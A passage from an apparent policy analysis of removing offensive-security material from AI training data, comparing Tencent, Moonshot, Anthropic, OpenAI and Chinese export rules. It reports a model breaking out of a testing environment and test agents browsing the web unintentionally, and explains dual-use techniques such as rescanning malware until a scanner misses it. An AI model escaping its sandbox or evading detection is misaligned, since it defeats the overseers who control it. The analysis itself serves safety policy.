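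Tencent says the security data it kept was defensive, with priority given to proof-of-concept work. It therefore seems to have kept material on reproducing vulnerabilities and removed material on developing exploits. For some flaws, these are very different skills. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but very few could do anything useful with them.

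For other flaws, a proof of concept is nearly the same as a working attack. A tester checking for Log4Shell and an intruder exploiting it type almost the same placeholder, and what happens next depends on the server it points to. The bookshop's proof of concept is two lines of input, which a thief would also type. Tencent's filtering should therefore help most against attacks that need a long and delicate program, and least against simple website flaws, where triggering the flaw is most of the attack.

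Training on reproduction also prepares a model well for exploit development. Reproduction was the only security task Xiaomi's model was trained on, and its score on ExploitGym rose from 0.2% to 17.8%, though better programming ability must account for part of the gain.

Tencent hasn't made clear which training stage it filtered. Reuters reports only that the filtering happened "during training". The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布* that Tencent greatly expanded both pretraining and the later stages after releasing a preview on 28 August. The preview has the same 770 billion parameters as the final model. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the page that accompanies the preview's weights, calls it an early version of Hy4 with room to improve in both pretraining and the later stages. If Tencent continued training the preview instead of starting again, the final model also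 learned from whatever security material the preview was trained on.

Anyone could investigate this, because the preview's weights have been public since August. Running both versions on the same exploit tests would be a poor substitute for Moonshot's comparison, since Hy4 also had more training of other kinds. But if Hy4 were better at programming and no better at exploits, that would be some evidence that the filter worked.

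### The claim of no higher risk

Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's in-house testers saw no evidence of increased risk from Hy4, either in attacks on software or in getting round its protections. UA.News reports more narrowly that the testers found no significant concerns "in the tested areas".

Neither version makes clear what Tencent compared the model with. If it was other open-weight models, the standard was low. In August, Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Those weights are now public, as are those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 85.7% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. Hy4 could match either model and still pose no higher risk than models people can already download.

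Press accounts of the launch give no scores and don't name the tests, whereas Moonshot reported that its removal had an effect of 9.5 points on its own exploit test. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November with a safety evaluation card. To support the company's claim, the card would have to compare Hy4 with an unfiltered version, or at least with the preview, and show what happens after somebody fine-tunes the model on exploits.

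Fine-tuning Hy4 is feasible. Its licence permits modification, and Tencent supplies fine-tuning resources with the weights. At the same precision, Hy4 is a little over a quarter of the size of K3.1 Pro, so a small group would find it easier to train.

A low exploit score wouldn't necessarily be caused by the filter either. Tencent concedes that Hy4 trails the best closed models considerably on its hardest internal tests, including long programming tasks, as IT之家 reports. A model that loses track of long tasks will write poor exploits whatever its training data contained. Hy4 isn't weak by open-model standards, though. Tencent (2026) claims it ranks second among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several general tests.

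It is just as hard to judge how much the cut weakened Hy4's useful abilities. Tencent reports that Hy4 beat the preview by 19.1% on a game-development benchmark, but the extra training could have produced that gain and hidden a loss from the cut. The launch coverage doesn't mention patching or code review.

Tencent also announced a smaller model, Hy4 flash, on 17 November. The announcement describes the model's design, training and running costs but does not mention a cyber filter. Hy4 flash uses 12 billion parameters for each token, compared with 49 billion for Hy4, so it is much cheaper to run and may appeal more to criminals who want to automate simple attacks. If Tencent trained it on the unfiltered data, Hy4's filter would matter less.

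### Reverse engineering and flaw finding

Malware analysts could lose the most from Tencent's cut, because the programs they study seldom come with source code. They also have an unusual need for open-weight models. *CyberSecQwen-4B* (2026), which argues for small security models that defenders can run themselves, gives the example of a malware reverse engineer who shouldn't paste a sample into a hosted service because the data may be sensitive.

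Hosted models also tend to refuse this kind of work. If developers block reverse engineering in hosted models and leave it out of open ones, analysts will have to rely on specialist products.

Removing reverse-engineering material also hinders attackers. Praetorian had to reverse engineer Exchange, a closed product, to reconstruct the ProxyLogon flaws, and a criminal who wants to turn Microsoft's monthly patches into exploits needs the same skill. But free programs called decompilers can turn a binary into rough source code, and a model that reads source code well can work from that. Textbooks on processors and compilers, which no sensible filter would remove, teach much of the rest. Filtering probably makes a model slower and less reliable at reverse engineering, for attackers and defenders, without taking the ability away.

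The flaw-finding that Tencent kept is useful to attackers, and its own researchers have shown that the software around a model can improve a related skill, reproducing flaws. Tencent (2026) tested Xuanwu Atuin AI, its security lab's multi-agent system, on the reproduction benchmark CyberGym. Running on the open-weight model GLM-5.1, the system solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) at the first attempt. GLM-5.1's developer had reported 68.7% using Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Tencent attributes the difference to system design, security-specific skills and control of the workflow, though other settings may account for part of it because different companies ran the two tests. An attacker could build a similar system around Hy4. The lab's system also analyses binaries and produces evidence that a flaw is exploitable, so Tencent's own defenders evidently find both abilities useful.

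Anthropic uses almost the same categories to screen requests to Opus 5. OpenAI is stricter and limits GPT-6 Astra to code review and patching, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). So Tencent's categories are a reasonable summary of what the industry considers offensive. But a company that hosts its model can make an exception for a malware analyst, which Tencent can't do for people who download Hy4.

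### China's draft export rules

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce unveiled plans to ban exports of certain AI tools, Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard. The draft covers tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Large language models that the government considers "world-leading" could also face restrictions on deployment abroad.

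A data filter can't easily use these categories because they describe targets and effects. A Linux kernel exploit works on both a ministry's server and a bookshop's, and its code doesn't show which one somebody will attack. Industrial and military equipment is a partial exception, because some of it uses its own software and protocols. For everything else, a developer could only test the finished model and argue about whether it is "capable" of such attacks. Almost any strong agent might be capable of attacking a badly defended government office.

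Publishing weights makes them available in every country, so an export rule could affect open-weight releases most. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson present this, along with the cuts at Tencent and Moonshot, as following the government's proposal. Tencent and Moonshot both cited the risk of misuse, and the timing fits either explanation.

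An export ban and a filter also have different aims. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. If so, the government would want Chinese users to keep them, whereas a filter removes them for everyone. To serve both aims, a company could keep an unfiltered model in China and publish a filtered one, much as Moonshot already has two versions.

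| Who draws the line | Where it applies | What remains | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, K3.1 Pro | Mid-training and RL | General coding and debugging | Security-related data |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Training, at an unspecified stage | Finding and fixing flaws | Exploit development, reverse engineering, penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Users' requests | Searching source code for flaws | Work on binaries, penetration testing, exploit generation |
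| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Users' requests | Code review and patching | Proof-of-concept exploits |
| China's draft rules | Exports | Tools outside the listed categories, unless "world-leading" | Tools that can attack infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets |

### From every CVE entry to one malware scan

In a short online post, a writer with a background in cybersecurity proposed removing far more than Tencent did. The writer would keep all specific vulnerabilities and exploits, including every CVE entry, out of the training data for the most advanced models. The writer would also remove explanations of whole classes of flaw, the defences built into operating systems, and tools such as Metasploit and fuzzers (programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until it breaks). More tentatively, the writer suggested removing the code of commonly attacked software,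 such as the part of Linux that handles internet traffic.

The writer expected such material to be easy to detect and narrow enough to remove without making a model noticeably worse at anything else. Detection has proved fairly easy, judging by the RedSage team's classifier, but the material has not proved narrow enough to remove without harming other uses. Administrators need CVE entries to know what to update, and a programmer's assistant that had never read about memory errors would be dangerous to use. The writer acknowledged that penetration testers and some others would want the missing knowledge, and suggested that they train narrower models of their own.

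The proposal was partly meant to stop a model from attacking systems on its own initiative, a separate risk from criminals using it. That worry has become more concrete. Ding and Anderson mention that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tencent disclosed in October that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. A filter might restrain a model acting on its own more than one helping an attacker, because the attacker could supply a writeup. But a model with internet access could look up the writeup itself.

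The writer also warned that the plan could fail if a model became good enough at acting and learning from what it read to make up for the missing knowledge, or strong enough to invent the techniques itself. The writer thought both were some way off. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agents did make up for missing knowledge by acting and learning from what they read, and the previously unknown flaws that Mythos Preview found suggest that models are becoming able to invent techniques.

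At the other extreme, the BigCode project scanned for malware when it built StarCoder2, a family of open coding models released in 2024. Its researchers ran the antivirus program ClamAV over the code they had collected for The Stack v2. ClamAV compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious software. The researchers added signatures from another publisher and left out those with a high risk of false alarms. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

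Removing so little data can hardly damage a coding model. But it also misses most of the hacking material that worries people, since an exploit or a writeup needn't match any known malware signature. Slightly rewriting a malicious program can be enough to defeat a signature, and source code often looks different from the compiled programs that antivirus companies collect. Some false alarms are also likely, because an analyst's report or a detection rule may quote the pattern the scanner looks for.

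### Why narrow targets need better classifiers

The earlier formula for harmless text lost, f(1 − s) / (rs), gets worse as the target gets rarer. Suppose that one document in 10,000 belongs to the target, roughly the share that the malware scan removed. A classifier that catches 90% of those documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would remove eleven harmless documents for every correct one:

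(0.001 × 0.9999) / (0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 11

The filter would delete only about 0.1% of the corpus. But if security text made up 0.5% of the corpus and all the mistakes were in that text, the filter would delete a fifth of the security text to remove a target one-fiftieth that size.

Filtering in two steps would help. A topic classifier could first select the security text, and a second classifier, trained only to distinguish the target from other security text, could then choose what to remove. About one in fifty of the selected documents would be a target. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the filter would remove about one harmless document for every two target documents. However, each step would miss some of the target. If each caught 90% of the target documents it received, the filter would remove 81% of them overall.

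Nobody has published a classifier that separates offensive from defensive security text this accurately. Li and colleagues came closest when they had Mixtral rate GitHub passages for their unlearning experiments, but they didn't report its error rate.

### Five narrower targets

The table compares five targets narrower than Tencent's. Except for what the named organisations did, the entries are inferred from the cases and from how attackers work, and no one has tested them as filters of this kind.

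| Target | Who has proposed or tried it | Can a filter recognise it? | Who loses most? | What can attackers get anyway? | Could a model work it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for recent or unpatched flaws | GitHub removed one in 2021, but as a website | Fairly well, when the file gives a CVE number | Penetration testers and rule writers | The same exploit, through a search | Often, from a patch or description |
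| Source code of malware and ransomware | BigCode, with a scanner | Known samples well, new ones badly | Malware analysts | Leaked source code and rented tools | Mostly, from ordinary programming |
| Attack tools for industrial control systems | China's draft rules name infrastructure, though not as a data filter | The subject well, the purpose badly | A small group of specialists | Relatively little | Partly, from equipment manuals |
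| Techniques for evading detection | Tencent tested for help with bypassing protections | Badly | Detection engineers | Many published tricks, some out of date | By trial and error against a scanner |
| Cyber tasks in RL environments | Moonshot removed them, and Anthropic says it avoided them | Well, apart from debugging tasks | Penetration testers who want exploits written for them | Other models and public exercises | Partly, through practice at coding |

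Recent exploits are an attractive target for filtering because they do the most immediate harm, as in March 2021. A developer could remove exploit code only for the vulnerabilities in CISA's public catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. Figures from Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues imply that attackers had used only about 2,100 of the roughly 9,500 vulnerabilities with public exploit code. A filter limited to those 2,100 would keep the exploit code for nearly four-fifths of the vulnerabilities.

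This target would spare most of the material testers learn from, but attackers learn from it too. The remaining exploits teach the same techniques, so the model would lose facts that an attacker can look up but keep the skill of writing exploits. As with Log4Shell, the corpus will never include the newest flaws. Filtering for this target seems to offer little protection at any threshold.

Ransomware is a weak filter target for a different reason. A backup program walks through a disk, encrypts copies of the files and sends them to another machine. Ransomware does much the same, except that it destroys the originals and keeps the key from their owner. A model that can write the backup program needs very little more knowledge to write ransomware. The source code of several malicious programs has also leaked, including Mirai in 2016 and the Babuk ransomware in 2021, and criminals have built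 new versions from both. Removing the samples that a scanner recognises still takes little effort, and few users would notice, but it shouldn't count for much when a developer judges whether an open model is safe to release.

Industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, water works and factories, come closest to the biology case. Writing about them is easy to find because it uses distinctive names for protocols and equipment, and relatively few people work on the subject. Li and colleagues avoided questions about attacking power grids even in a benchmark about hacking. Knowledge of the attack tools, at least, seems to meet O'Brien and colleagues' condition for successful filtering, which is that the knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents.

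A document's purpose is harder to recognise. The malware that cut off power in part of Kyiv in 2016 opened circuit breakers by sending ordinary commands in the grid's own protocols, and much of the information its developers needed was in technical standards that engineers use every day. A filter could remove published attack tools and analyses of past attacks and leave the standards, though this would make the model somewhat less useful to the specialists who defend these systems. It would not hinder attackers who stop a plant through its office computers. In 2021 criminals put ransomware on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company shut the pipeline down itself.

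Evasion is probably the worst candidate for a narrower filter. A filter that removed material on disguising attacks would also remove Roth's Log4Shell rule. Ordinary software companies use some of the same techniques to scramble their code and protect it from copying. Published tricks help attackers only so much, because security companies read the same posts and update their products. An agent with a copy of the scanner on its own machine can change a program and rescan it until the scanner no longer flags it, which depends more on persistence and programming ability than on anything the agent learned from a document.

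RL tasks are easier to remove cleanly because it is usually clear from their scoring programs what they teach, and the advisories and detection rules stay in the corpus. The model loses practice, which affects skill more directly than facts do. Neither Moonshot's result nor Opus 5's scores isolate the effect of practice, but the available evidence suggests that a small cut is most likely to matter if it removes practice.

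Removing the tasks also has limits. Tasks built from ordinary bug repairs will still teach some reproduction, and attackers can supply their own training exercises. Alias Robotics estimated that all its training of a small model would cost a few hundred dollars in rented computing, although the company started with its own collection of recorded attempts. Training a model of Hy4's size this way would cost far more, and an attacker would first need exercises hard enough to teach it something new. Many attackers would instead pick another model. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that stripping offensive material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".
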